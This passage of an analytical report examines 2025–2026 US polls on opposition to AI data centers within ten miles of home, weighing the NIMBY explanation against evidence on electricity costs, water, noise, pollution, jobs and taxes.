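| Annenberg | "in your area" | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | Within three miles | 28% (January 2026), 41% (July 2026), 50% (October 2026) |
| Rasmussen | In the community | 52% (June 2026), 57% (November 2026) |

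Change Research has the longest series. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building data centers across the country and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it. Support for building them near home fell from 37% to between 17% and 18%.

Some of the increase in opposition came from people who had not taken a side. In March 2025, 23% neither supported nor opposed a data center near home, compared with about 9% in April 2026. But opposition also grew among people who did take a side, from 52% to 81%. Change Research does not say whether it used the same wording throughout, and in April it used two versions. Since those versions gave almost identical results for a data center near home, a similar change in wording could not explain a rise of more than 30 points.

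Heatmap's polls also show a steep rise in opposition. Its August 2025 poll found 43% in support and 42% opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. The two series are not fully independent because Heatmap's pollster, Embold Research, is part of Change Research. Any peculiarity in how the company finds respondents could affect both.

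The Annenberg survey provides the strongest evidence of a change because most of its respondents took part twice. Opposition rose by 11.8 points in four months in the full samples (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, it rose by 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1), so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the increase.

Support in the Annenberg survey fell by about 7 points, and the share choosing "neither" fell by about 5. Strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%, while milder opposition fell from 18% to 16%. Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so the increase did not come only from Democrats turning against a Trump policy. Views of AI itself barely changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 39% expected AI to have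 a negative impact on the country, statistically unchanged from the spring.

Rasmussen's increase is much less certain. Rasmussen Reports found 52% opposition among likely voters interviewed on June 21–23, which the firm later called its July result because it published the poll on July 2. By November 15–17, after the midterms, opposition was 57% and support had fallen from 39% to 35%, according to Rasmussen's *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. The margin of error on the five-point rise is about 4.2 points before accounting for weighting. A design effect of 1.3 would raise it to about 4.8 points, so whether the increase is statistically significant could depend on rounding alone.

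## What "within 10 miles" adds to the opposition

A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, slightly more than the land area of New York City. The three-mile circle in Politico's polls covers about 28 square miles. At the average U.S. density of roughly 95 people per square mile, about 30,000 people would live inside the larger circle and fewer than 3,000 inside the smaller one. A site 10 miles away is often in another town, yet only 13% of CNBC's respondents would support a data center within that distance.

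### Data centers people already live near

Many voters already live within 10 miles of a data center. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, calculated for Pew Research Center that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. Another 4% live that close only to a planned one. The share within 10 miles must be higher. These figures cover all data centers, including some that have little to do with AI.

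People who live near a data center see its effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs much as other people do, according to Seets and Radde. If they also oppose new data centers at the same rate as other people, 38% of the opponents in CNBC's poll, or about 24% of all registered voters, oppose new ones and live within five miles of an existing one.

Most opponents who live within five miles of a data center probably don't know it. In the Milltown Partners poll in May, only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home, Axios reports. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), an article in Fortune, cites this result as showing that only 8% of opponents "actually live near one", but the poll measured what people knew, so it can't support that claim. Bove also reports that 23% of all voters thought there might be a data center near their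 home, including 8% who were sure. If 38% of opponents live within five miles of one, only about one in five of them knows about it, unless people take "near" to mean much less than five miles.

A person can live near an old data center and oppose a new one without contradiction. They may never have noticed a small facility in an office park but expect a new AI campus to be much bigger. The finding does suggest that most opponents are relying on what they have read or heard about data centers rather than on experience with one.

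How much the exact distance matters is also unclear. In October, Politico found that 50% opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 63% within 10 miles in CNBC's poll, although a closer building should attract more opposition. Differences in the pollsters' methods probably explain the gap, but many respondents may also take "10 miles" to mean "around here". A pollster could test this by asking half the sample about three miles and the other half about 10.

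### The June poll about the same distance

Ipsos asked about a 10-mile distance four months before CNBC did, in a poll for Reuters on June 18–22, 2026. It interviewed 1,262 adults, including 978 registered voters, from a panel recruited by random sampling. Among the registered voters, 29% had heard a lot about debates over data centers, 52% a little and 18% nothing.

The pollsters then asked two questions with the same answer choices, one about building new data centers in the United States and the other about a data center "being built within 10 miles of your home". The same people answered both, so the difference between the results shows how much being close to home adds to the opposition.

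| Registered voters' answer | In the US | Within 10 miles | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 5% | 3% | −2 |
| Somewhat support | 12% | 8% | −4 |
| Neither support nor oppose | 33% | 25% | −8 |
| Somewhat oppose | 22% | 15% | −7 |
| Strongly oppose | 26% | 47% | +21 |
| Skipped the question | 2% | 2% | 0 |

In total, 48% opposed building data centers in the country and 61% opposed building one within 10 miles of home, a difference of 13 points. (The two kinds of opposition near home add up to 62% because of rounding.) Support was 17% for building them in the country and 11% for building one within 10 miles.

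Chance cannot explain the 13-point rise in opposition. The margin of error on the change depends on how many people switched in each direction. If 13% switched to opposition and nobody switched away from it, the margin is 2.1 points. Even if each person's answers to the two questions were unrelated, the margin would be only 4.4 points.

The larger change was in strong opposition, which rose by 21 points, from about a quarter of voters to almost half. So specifying the distance turned some neutral people and supporters into opponents, and also made many existing opponents strongly opposed. The published accounts of CNBC's poll report only total opposition, so they don't show this second effect.

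Question order may have affected the result, because respondents answered a question about building data centers in the country just before the one about data centers near home. Someone who had just supported data centers in general may have felt freer to make an exception for their own area. Change Research found a similar pattern in April, with support falling further for data centers in voters' own communities and near their homes.

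### From June to October

The June figures are very close to CNBC's. Opposition within 10 miles was 61% in June and 63% in October, and support was 11% and 13%. The margin of error on the change in opposition combines the chance errors of both polls:

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/978 + 0.63 × 0.37/500) = 5.2 points

The two-point increase is well within that margin. The true change could be anywhere from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 7, so the two polls neither confirm nor rule out the increase that other pollsters found over the summer. CNBC's result is unlikely to be a fluke, though, because a different firm using a different sample got nearly the same answer for the same distance.

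CNBC asked about an "AI data center", while Ipsos's 10-mile question didn't mention AI. Most Ipsos respondents probably had AI in mind anyway, because Ipsos had just asked them about data centers "that support AI and computing services".

The parties seem to have moved further apart. Ipsos published party results only for adults, not for registered voters:

| Adults | Opposed in the US | Opposed within 10 miles | Added by distance (points) | In support in the US | In support within 10 miles |
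|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 38% | 56% | 18 | 24% | 15% |
| Independents and others | 43% | 57% | 14 | 15% | 8% |
| Democrats | 57% | 68% | 11 | 11% | 7% |

In CNBC's October poll, 80% of Democrats were opposed, 12 points more than in June, and 24% of Republicans were supportive, 9 points more. The margins of error on these changes are about 7 to 8 points for Democrats and 7 for Republicans, or slightly more with weighting. Both changes are probably real differences between the polls, though both are less than twice their margins.

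The polls may have sorted leaners differently, but that would not explain the change. CNBC counted Republican leaners as Republicans. Ipsos put 460 of its 1,262 respondents under "independent/something else", a group so large that it probably includes both parties' leaners. Only 8% of that group were in support, so counting some of them as Republicans would probably have pushed Republican support in June below 15% and made the later increase look larger. Moving Democratic leaners would probably have lowered the 68% as well.

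Counting adults instead of registered voters made little difference either, since 59% of adults and 61% of registered voters in the whole June sample were opposed. Trump may be part of the explanation, because he promoted data centers loudly between the two polls. That could have won over some Republicans while pushing Democrats toward opposition, and these shifts would have largely canceled out in the national figure. CNBC's different interview methods or its use of the words "AI data center" could also have affected the parties differently.

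### The not-in-my-backyard argument

A not-in-my-backyard (NIMBY) attitude means accepting that a facility should be built but opposing it near one's own home. Rasmussen Reports used the phrase in the headline of its June poll on data centers. If CNBC's result reflects this attitude, voters want the country to build AI and object only to the location of the data centers, so developers could satisfy them by choosing remote sites.

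Few voters seem to want data centers built elsewhere but not near them. In Ipsos's late-June poll, only 17% of registered voters supported building data centers in the United States, so at most 17% could have held that view. The real share was probably closer to 6%, because most of the 11% who would support one within 10 miles presumably supported building them elsewhere too. A looser definition would also include people who were neutral about building data centers in the country but opposed one near home.

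Earlier that month, Ipsos found 33% of adults agreed that building data centers rapidly was mainly a good thing, while 64% disagreed (Reuters, 2026).

The best evidence for the premise is that 61% of adults and 75% of Republicans in the late-June poll agreed that data centers are necessary for the United States to remain competitive in AI. But 38% of adults said this statement described their views only "somewhat well", and 24% chose "very well" or "extremely well". People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. In the same series, 76% said they were concerned about data centers' environmental impact, and 50% said that building them creates jobs and is good for the economy.

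Calling data centers necessary is also different from supporting them. Among registered voters, 64% accepted the statement about competition and 48% opposed building data centers in the country. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of voters must have held both views. In June, Noble Predictive Insights made voters choose between the drawbacks and benefits of more data centers for The Center Square's Voters' Voice Poll (2026). In that poll, 54% said more data centers were not worth the potential strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% instead said they were important for national security and competing with China.

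In the ITIF poll, adults supported building more data centers in America for online banking, streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%. (ITIF calls this a majority, but it is a plurality.) For training AI models, 31% supported building more and 33% opposed it. Republican voters supported data centers for AI by 46% to 24%, while Democratic voters opposed them by 41% to 29%. The premise that voters support AI data centers in general therefore fits Republicans much better than Democrats.

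CNBC's question about pausing AI development gives a more direct test. It found that 32% of voters wanted development to continue, so at most 32 of the 63 points of opposition to a nearby data center could have come from this group. If nearly all supporters of a nearby data center also wanted development to continue, the maximum falls to about 19 points, or three in ten opponents. Some of the 52% who preferred a pause may still want AI once there are rules.

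### Whether the objection is only to the location

If almost everyone who opposed building data centers in the country also opposed one near home, then 13 of the 61 percentage points of opposition in June, about a fifth, came from people who objected only to a data center within 10 miles. The other 48 points came from people who objected wherever it was built. Among Republicans, opposition based only on location made up a larger share, at 18 of 56 points, or about a third.

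Respondents to the ITIF poll mostly did not dislike large developments near home in general. Of ten developments, a data center was the only one with more opponents than supporters. Adults supported a new warehouse in their community by 44% to 23%, a road or highway by 48% to 18%, and a power plant or other electric infrastructure by 35% to 33%. Asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred a data center. Even among Republican voters, 44% preferred empty land.

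Seb Wride of Public First attributed this to growing concern about AI in general. An analyst at Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, told Fortune that what these opponents oppose "is AI", according to Bove. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear power plants. The institute found that people judged the other facilities on their own advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centers based on their views of the AI industry.

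Other evidence suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, opposition to local data centers rose, but views of AI's impact did not change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Growing dislike of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that when they asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views of local data centers in their own words, only 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry.

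These findings are compatible. General distrust of AI may make people unwilling to give data centers the benefit of the doubt, while news about electricity, water or local projects may change their minds about the buildings themselves. An open-ended question also captures only the reasons that come to mind first. But the 13% figure is a good reason not to assume that everyone who opposes a data center opposes AI.

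### Whether remote sites would satisfy voters

Voters' views on where to build data centers seem at first to match the NIMBY argument. In the June poll, Ipsos found that 77% of adults agreed that data centers should be built in remote areas, away from residential communities, including 84% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats.

But someone who wants no data centers at all can agree with that statement, because they would still prefer a remote one to a nearby one. Among registered voters, 79% agreed and 48% opposed building data centers in the country. At least 27% of voters must therefore have done both, which is more than half of those opposed. A remote site would not win these voters' support. The 77% also includes 33% who said the statement described their views only somewhat well.

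Some objections would apply even to a data center at a remote site. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that half of adults told Pew in the summer that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. If a data center does raise prices on a regional power grid, it can raise them for homes much more than 10 miles away.

Developers are already moving out of cities. According to Seets and Radde, 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Building there reduces the number of people within 10 miles of each site, but it also brings data centers to people who may have chosen to live far from large buildings. Even a remote site has neighbors, and a developer who wanted to avoid all opposition would need a site with no opponents within 10 miles, an area of 314 square miles.

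### Whom the argument fits

The NIMBY argument fits MAGA supporters better than any other group in CNBC's poll. Nearly 55% of them wanted AI development to continue. If that 55% opposed a nearby data center at the 40% rate that UA.News gives for all MAGA supporters, about 22% of the group wanted AI development to continue but opposed a data center near home. The real share is probably somewhat lower, because people who favor AI are more likely to accept data centers. It could be much lower if most of them took neither side on a data center near home.

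The argument also fits some other Republicans, since location added more to their opposition in June than to any other group's. It fits few Democrats, because only 11% of them supported building data centers in the country in June, and so few could drop their support over a nearby location.

Pollsters can also test for self-interest by asking about compensation. In its June survey, the National Security Institute asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for all residents would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000. It rose with income, to $25,000 for households earning $75,000 to $150,000 and to $50,000 for those earning more. But 22% said it would take more than $1 million.

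The $10,000 median suggests that many people see a data center as a local harm that money could offset, which fits the NIMBY argument. However, the payment was hypothetical, and someone who objects to AI on principle might also accept $10,000 for a building they expect to get anyway. The result is stronger evidence that opposition is often conditional than that it is selfish. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centers, also describes public opinion as "conditional acceptance". It bases this on Pew's January finding that far more people saw harm than benefit in data centers, which would fit outright rejection just as well. The rebate survey supports the description better, at least for the people who named an amount they would accept.

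### Objections to the label

Researchers who study protests against wind farms have argued about the word NIMBY for decades. In *NIMBY or not?*, van der Horst (2007) points out that supporters of a project often use the word to discredit their opponents. Its meaning is also vague, since it can refer to one person's motives, a community's attitudes or a protest group's tactics. Maarten Wolsink, whose work van der Horst discusses, distinguished selfish objections to wind farms from objections to wind power itself, to the planning process or to a particular project, and concluded that NIMBY was a myth.

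The label also assumes that society broadly supports the technology, so that opposition is deviant and needs explaining. Pearce (2012) makes this objection in a blog post and credits it to Mhairi Aitken, whose 2010 paper *Why we still don't understand the social aspects of wind power* criticized key assumptions in research on that subject. The objection is stronger for data centers than for wind farms. About 80% of the British public supported wind energy when researchers were trying to explain why local people resisted it, whereas only 17% of American voters supported building data centers in June 2026. When most people do not support a technology, the gap between general and local opinion that selfishness is supposed to explain is much smaller.

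Wolsink made a related criticism in *Invalid theory impedes our understanding* (2006), which is about protests against centers for asylum seekers. Another researcher had treated the racial side of those protests as a cultural form of NIMBYism. Wolsink replied that tying such a complex subject to an invalid concept made the subject harder to understand. Calling opposition to data centers "NIMBY" could similarly lead people to overlook the views of AI behind some of it.

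People can oppose a technology even when they understand its benefits. Research on energy projects finds that opposition has many overlapping causes, which vary with local culture, history and geography. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes a different view, common among engineers, that people oppose a technology because they do not understand its benefits and that education will win them over.

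The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that a protest may express a real conflict between values that can't be measured on a common scale. A person might care about both clean energy and an unspoiled landscape without being able to say how much of one would make up for losing the other. She suggests that a fair decision process would help overcome such opposition. The 22% who would accept only a sum above $1 million may include people who object to a data center in this way, although some may have given that answer simply to refuse.

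Van der Horst defends part of the NIMBY idea. He argues that researchers who abandon the word may also be taking sides, because dropping it can imply that no opponents have selfish motives. He also thinks distance matters. In a Scottish study by Charles Warren and colleagues, people living 5 to 10 kilometers from a proposed wind farm were six times less opposed to it than people living within 5 kilometers. Van der Horst warns that the exact ratio depends on where the researchers drew the line, but such a large difference is hard to explain if people object only to the technology.

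He also warns that interviewees may hide selfish motives because they fear the NIMBY label. People near the proposed Scottish wind farm were less positive about wind power in general than people near an existing one, perhaps because the local dispute had affected their wider views. If the same happens with data centers, some of the 48% who oppose them nationally may really be worried about their own area, and the added 13 points would understate the importance of location. But this could have affected only part of the June result, because relatively few voters say they know of a data center near home.

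The Scottish research also found that opposition can fade once people have lived with a facility. Near the existing wind farm, 24% of interviewees said they had changed their minds because problems they had feared did not occur, and support was higher close to the turbines than farther away. Pew's data show no such pattern for data centers, perhaps because so many people do not know they live near one. Many future neighbors will have no experience of living near one, since 39% of planned data centers are in counties that currently have none.

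## Why people object, and which effects reach ten miles

Opponents give specific reasons for not wanting a data center nearby, even if they have never knowingly lived near one. In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their position in their own words. Jones reports that half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills.

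Fewer opponents mentioned AI itself. Engadget reports that 14% said they disliked or distrusted AI and 12% worried about it replacing workers. The 14% is close to the 13% who expressed distrust of AI when other researchers asked a similar open question in August. Two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, and 55% specifically mentioned jobs. Only 6% said AI was the future or inevitable.

Costs rank higher when people choose from a list. In a self-sponsored survey in May, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Higher energy or water prices came first at 59%, followed by pollution and other environmental harm at 50% and job losses from AI at 44%, according to Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). Only 27% would think about local jobs, and the same share would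 think about tax revenue.

A list reminds people of concerns they might not have mentioned on their own, which probably explains much of the difference. Verasight also combined energy and water prices into one answer and asked all respondents, while Gallup's figures cover only opponents.

Worry about the environment is also more closely linked to opposition than worry about energy is. In Gallup's March survey, 78% of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data center, compared with a small majority (52%) of those who did not. Opposition was 73% among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy and 65% among those who did not. Party probably accounts for part of the environmental gap, since Democrats tend to worry more about the environment.

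### What people expect and how much they know

In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,023 adults on June 2–4, majorities expected data centers to be mostly bad for the environment, water and electricity supplies, and energy costs where they are built (Rich Miller, *CBS poll*, 2026). Only 16% felt they knew a lot about data centers (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026). People who felt they knew less were less likely to favor one nearby, but opponents outnumbered supporters even among those who felt better informed.

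CBS News concluded that unfamiliarity contributes to people's unease. That is plausible, but people who like technology may also read more about data centers. Learning about a data center through a local dispute seems to have a different effect. Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026) reports an April poll of 1,003 registered voters, conducted for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. Rural voters in counties with disputed projects had heard the most about local data centers and were among the most hostile to them, with 46% unfavorable and 34% favorable. Voters nationally were slightly favorable, by 39% to 35%.

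Views of data centers' effects became more negative during the year. Kennedy reports that Pew Research Center asked about five effects in self-funded surveys in January and again in July and August. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose the most, from 30% to 49%. The share who thought they were bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%.

Views of the economic benefits also worsened. In January, 25% of people thought data centers were good for local jobs and 15% thought they were bad, while 23% thought they were good for local tax revenue and 12% thought they were bad, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). By August, the share who thought they were bad had risen to 24% for jobs and 21% for tax revenue.

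Rural residents may have particular reasons to object. Isabel Miller (2026) reports in *Survey* that University of Illinois and Purdue University researchers surveyed about 1,000 people and found rural residents more concerned than others about electricity costs and farmland. A new data center may take up farmland near rural homes, but it can affect the electricity bills of people far away.

### Electricity bills

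A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Utilities have large fixed costs for power plants, lines and other equipment, which they spread over all the electricity they sell. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average price of 10 cents. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $100 million to costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million because the utility has to build new plants and lines, the average rises to about 10.8 cents.

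Data centers use power steadily, according to a memo hosted by the developer CloudHQ. A customer with steady demand buys more electricity for each unit of capacity the utility has to build, so it helps pay for more of the fixed costs. But this helps other customers only if the data center pays enough to cover the costs it adds.

The strongest evidence that data centers have lowered bills comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study of US states from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by the electricity industry. Developers look for places with cheap power, so comparing prices in states with many and few data centers would not isolate the data centers' effect on prices. To estimate that effect, the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947.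 Fiber-optic cables often follow the highways, and developers build data centers near the cables, but a 1947 road plan should not otherwise affect today's electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output.

Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. They calculate that growth from 2019 to 2024 cut the average customer's rates by 6%. But their estimate for those years alone is half as large, which implies a cut of just under 3%. They found almost no effect in simpler comparisons without the highway data. The study is therefore stronger evidence that data centers did not raise average rates before 2025 than it is for any particular size of cut.

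Other research is mixed. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report found that growth in electricity demand tended to go with lower rates, and that aging lines and extreme weather were major causes of higher bills, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, notes an exception for the PJM region in the laboratory's recent work. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data center.

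PJM runs the power grid and wholesale market for 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years, and buys more of this capacity when it expects higher demand. The price for keeping one megawatt available for a day rose from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The price has been above $320 in every auction since, even with a price cap.

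Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's market, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four auctions. This is an estimate of how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers, and the monitor has a position in the dispute, since it wants data centers to bring their own power plants. PJM (2026) points out that the value of an auction is not the total cost to customers, because utilities' own plants or separate contracts cover some of the power.

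Data centers can still raise a household's power bill substantially. Through their effect on the capacity market, they added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. In June 2025, New Jersey's utility regulator named PJM's capacity prices as the main cause of bill increases of about $23 to $28 a month, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* The regulator did not calculate how much of the increase data centers caused.

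Some accounts blame data centers for too much. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) attributed an entire one-year jump in PJM's wholesale costs to them. By the monitor's figures, costs in the first half of 2026 were $38.34 per megawatt-hour higher than a year earlier, much more than the $11.11 it attributes to data centers. Fuel costs and transmission bottlenecks also pushed up prices. But data centers may have worsened the bottlenecks, and the $11.11 leaves out any such effect.

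These costs depend little on distance from the data center. Maryland's customers are paying for PJM's higher capacity prices even though "Hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland," as David Lapp, the state's consumer advocate, said. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that, according to Lapp's office, data centers in other places will add about $1.6 billion in transmission costs to Maryland bills over ten years. A household 10 miles from a data center but on a different grid could avoid costs that a household 200 miles away has to pay.

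The historical study and the PJM figures are compatible, since a data center can spread fixed costs over more customers in one state and push up prices in another. Watten and colleagues measured average rates across the country through 2024, before the higher capacity prices took effect, while the monitor estimated one part of the cost in a region that was short of power plants. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of equipment such as gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result.

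Most forecasts show higher bills. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 planned projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. In Virginia, the legislature's auditor projected in 2024 that unconstrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month to the bill of a typical customer of the utility Dominion by 2040, according to *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (Hammer).

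These projections depend on how many data centers companies build. If utilities build for data centers that never open, other customers could have to pay for the unused equipment. In November, consumer advocates and PJM's monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction because of this kind of uncertainty (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). The monitor warned that including forecast data centers could add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the price cap would protect customers (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*).

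### Water

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water, which has to be replaced. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so a data center that used 100 megawatts and removed all its heat this way would need about 42 kilograms of water per second. That is nearly a million gallons a day, or about as much as 3,000 average American homes use.

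Actual water use can be far lower. Cool outside air can provide some of the cooling, and a closed system can reuse the same liquid, although removing heat without evaporation usually takes more electricity. Virginia's auditor found in the same 2024 report that most of the state's data centers used no more water than a large office building, but a few used much more. The power plants that supply a data center may also use water, sometimes in a different region.

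A data center's water use affects the people who share its water supply. They may include a town 30 miles downstream on the same river, but not a house two miles away that gets its water from somewhere else. The effect also depends on the season, because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when supplies may already be low. The cooling design and the state of the local supply are therefore better guides to a project's risk than whether a home is within 10 miles.

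### Noise and air pollution

Cooling fans, generators and turbines make noise, but it fades quickly with distance. In open air, the sound level from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles:

level at distance r = level at distance r₀ − 20 × log₁₀(r/r₀)

If a data center produces 60 decibels at 500 feet, about as loud as normal conversation, the level at one mile would be about 40 decibels. People might hear that on a quiet night, especially as a constant hum. At 10 miles the level would be about 20 decibels, which is usually below the background noise even in the countryside. Air, trees and buildings reduce the noise further. These estimates assume the sound comes from a single point, which a large campus is not, and noise can travel farther when it is low-pitched or in some weather. Even so, almost nobody 10 miles away would hear it.

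Air pollution can travel much farther. Some developers install gas turbines on site because they cannot get enough power from the grid in time. Turbines that burn natural gas normally produce little visible smoke, although Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026) describes them as belching black smoke. The turbines' main local pollutants are nitrogen oxides, which can irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Soot is more of a problem with diesel generators, which most data centers keep for power cuts and run mainly for tests.

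Nitrogen oxides are usually most concentrated near the source, but wind can carry ozone and fine particles for tens or hundreds of miles. A person 10 miles away could be exposed to both, though the amount depends on the turbines, their pollution controls and the weather. Engadget reports that SpaceX added gas turbines at a data center in Mississippi while facing a lawsuit over alleged Clean Air Act violations.

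### Land and home values

Most data centers take up a small part of the area within 10 miles, but some proposed campuses are enormous. Mother Jones describes a Utah project planned to cover more than twice the area of Manhattan. That would be at least 45 square miles, or about a seventh of the area within 10 miles. People may also object to new power lines that cross land far from the campus.

The effect on home values is harder to establish. Local critics say data centers lower them, according to Desjardins and Anderson's PBS story, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Noise or an unattractive view could put off buyers, but new tax revenue could pay for better schools or lower property taxes, which would make homes in the same county more attractive.

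Simply comparing home prices near data centers with prices elsewhere can make the centers seem to raise or lower home values. Many of Virginia's data centers are in wealthy suburbs near Washington, so homes near them may be expensive for other reasons. Elsewhere, developers may choose cheap industrial land near homes that already cost less. A better study would compare how prices near a data center changed after its announcement with how they changed in similar neighborhoods farther away.

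In *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents* (2011), the economist Lucas Davis found that home values and rents within two miles of new plants fell by 3% to 7% compared with similar neighborhoods. A data center with its own turbines might have a similar effect, while one without them might have a smaller effect. If the effect also reaches about two miles, most homes within 10 miles would see little or no change, because a two-mile circle covers only 4% of the area of a 10-mile one.

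### Jobs, taxes and the industry's reply

Data centers bring jobs, as the Data Center Coalition says, but Desjardins and Anderson report that the centers create fewer local jobs than the industry claims.

Most of the jobs are in construction. Virginia's auditor found that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet could have about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction but only about 50 full-time workers once it was running, around half of them contractors. In an area of average population density, that is about one permanent job for every 600 people within 10 miles. A campus with several buildings would employ more people, and some suppliers would benefit. Construction workers may come from far away and leave when the work is finished.

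Tax revenue can be much more important. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data center industries, data center taxes made up between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue, according to the auditor. Data centers can generate a lot of property tax because their computers are expensive, and they need few schools or other services. But the money goes to the county or city where the data center stands, so a neighbor just across the county line can hear it without sharing the revenue.

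Tax breaks reduce the benefit. The auditor reported that Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The state's actual loss depends on how many of the data centers would have come without the exemption, since Virginia could not have collected sales tax from companies that built in another state. Local governments can still gain overall while the state gives up revenue.

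The coalition's statement that operators intend to pay for their own energy has some support. Virginia's auditor found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service under the rates then in force, but it also expected growth to raise other customers' bills. A company can pay its share of a utility's costs while its demand raises the price of power for everyone.

### Which effects depend on living within ten miles

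| Effect | How far it usually reaches | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | The utility's territory or the regional power market | Strong for higher capacity costs in PJM; mixed for average rates elsewhere |
| Water | Everyone who shares the supply or watershed | Strong for how cooling uses water; local effects vary widely |
| Noise | Usually a mile or two at most | Strong for how sound fades; loudness depends on the site |
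| Air pollution from gas turbines | Highest nearby, but some pollutants travel tens of miles or more | Strong for how it spreads; exposure depends on the site |
| Land | The campus and its power lines | Strong, since the area is known from the plans |
| Home values | Probably a few miles | Weak for data centers; better for power plants |
| Construction jobs | Commuting distance or farther | Strong, but the jobs are temporary |
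| Permanent jobs | Mainly commuting distance | Strong that there are few for the size of the investment |
| Tax revenue | The county, city or state that collects it | Strong for payments; weaker for the gain after tax breaks |

At 10 miles, noise is rarely a problem and home values are unlikely to change much. Electricity costs can be a good reason to oppose a data center, but they would usually be about the same if it were 50 miles away on the same grid. Water and air pollution could affect someone 10 miles away, depending on the site. This makes it harder to explain why specifying 10 miles raised opposition by 13 points in the June Ipsos poll. Some people may have read "10 miles" as simply "nearby", and others may have assumed that the nearest data center would have the largest effect on their electricity bill.

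### Making developers pay for power

The voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump persuaded technology companies to sign, dates from March 2026 and has seven signatories, according to Watten and colleagues. It is only a promise, as Tom's Hardware points out, and cannot stop PJM from passing costs on to households.

In the fall, regulators were still arguing over who should pay for new power supplies. PJM planned a special purchase to make up for a shortage, and federal regulators questioned whether its plan would charge households for data centers' growth. The Energy News Beat reports that the Department of Energy said large users, "not American households," must pay for the power their projects need. On October 29, PJM proposed basing the charges on the growth of large customers' demand, according to Phillips.

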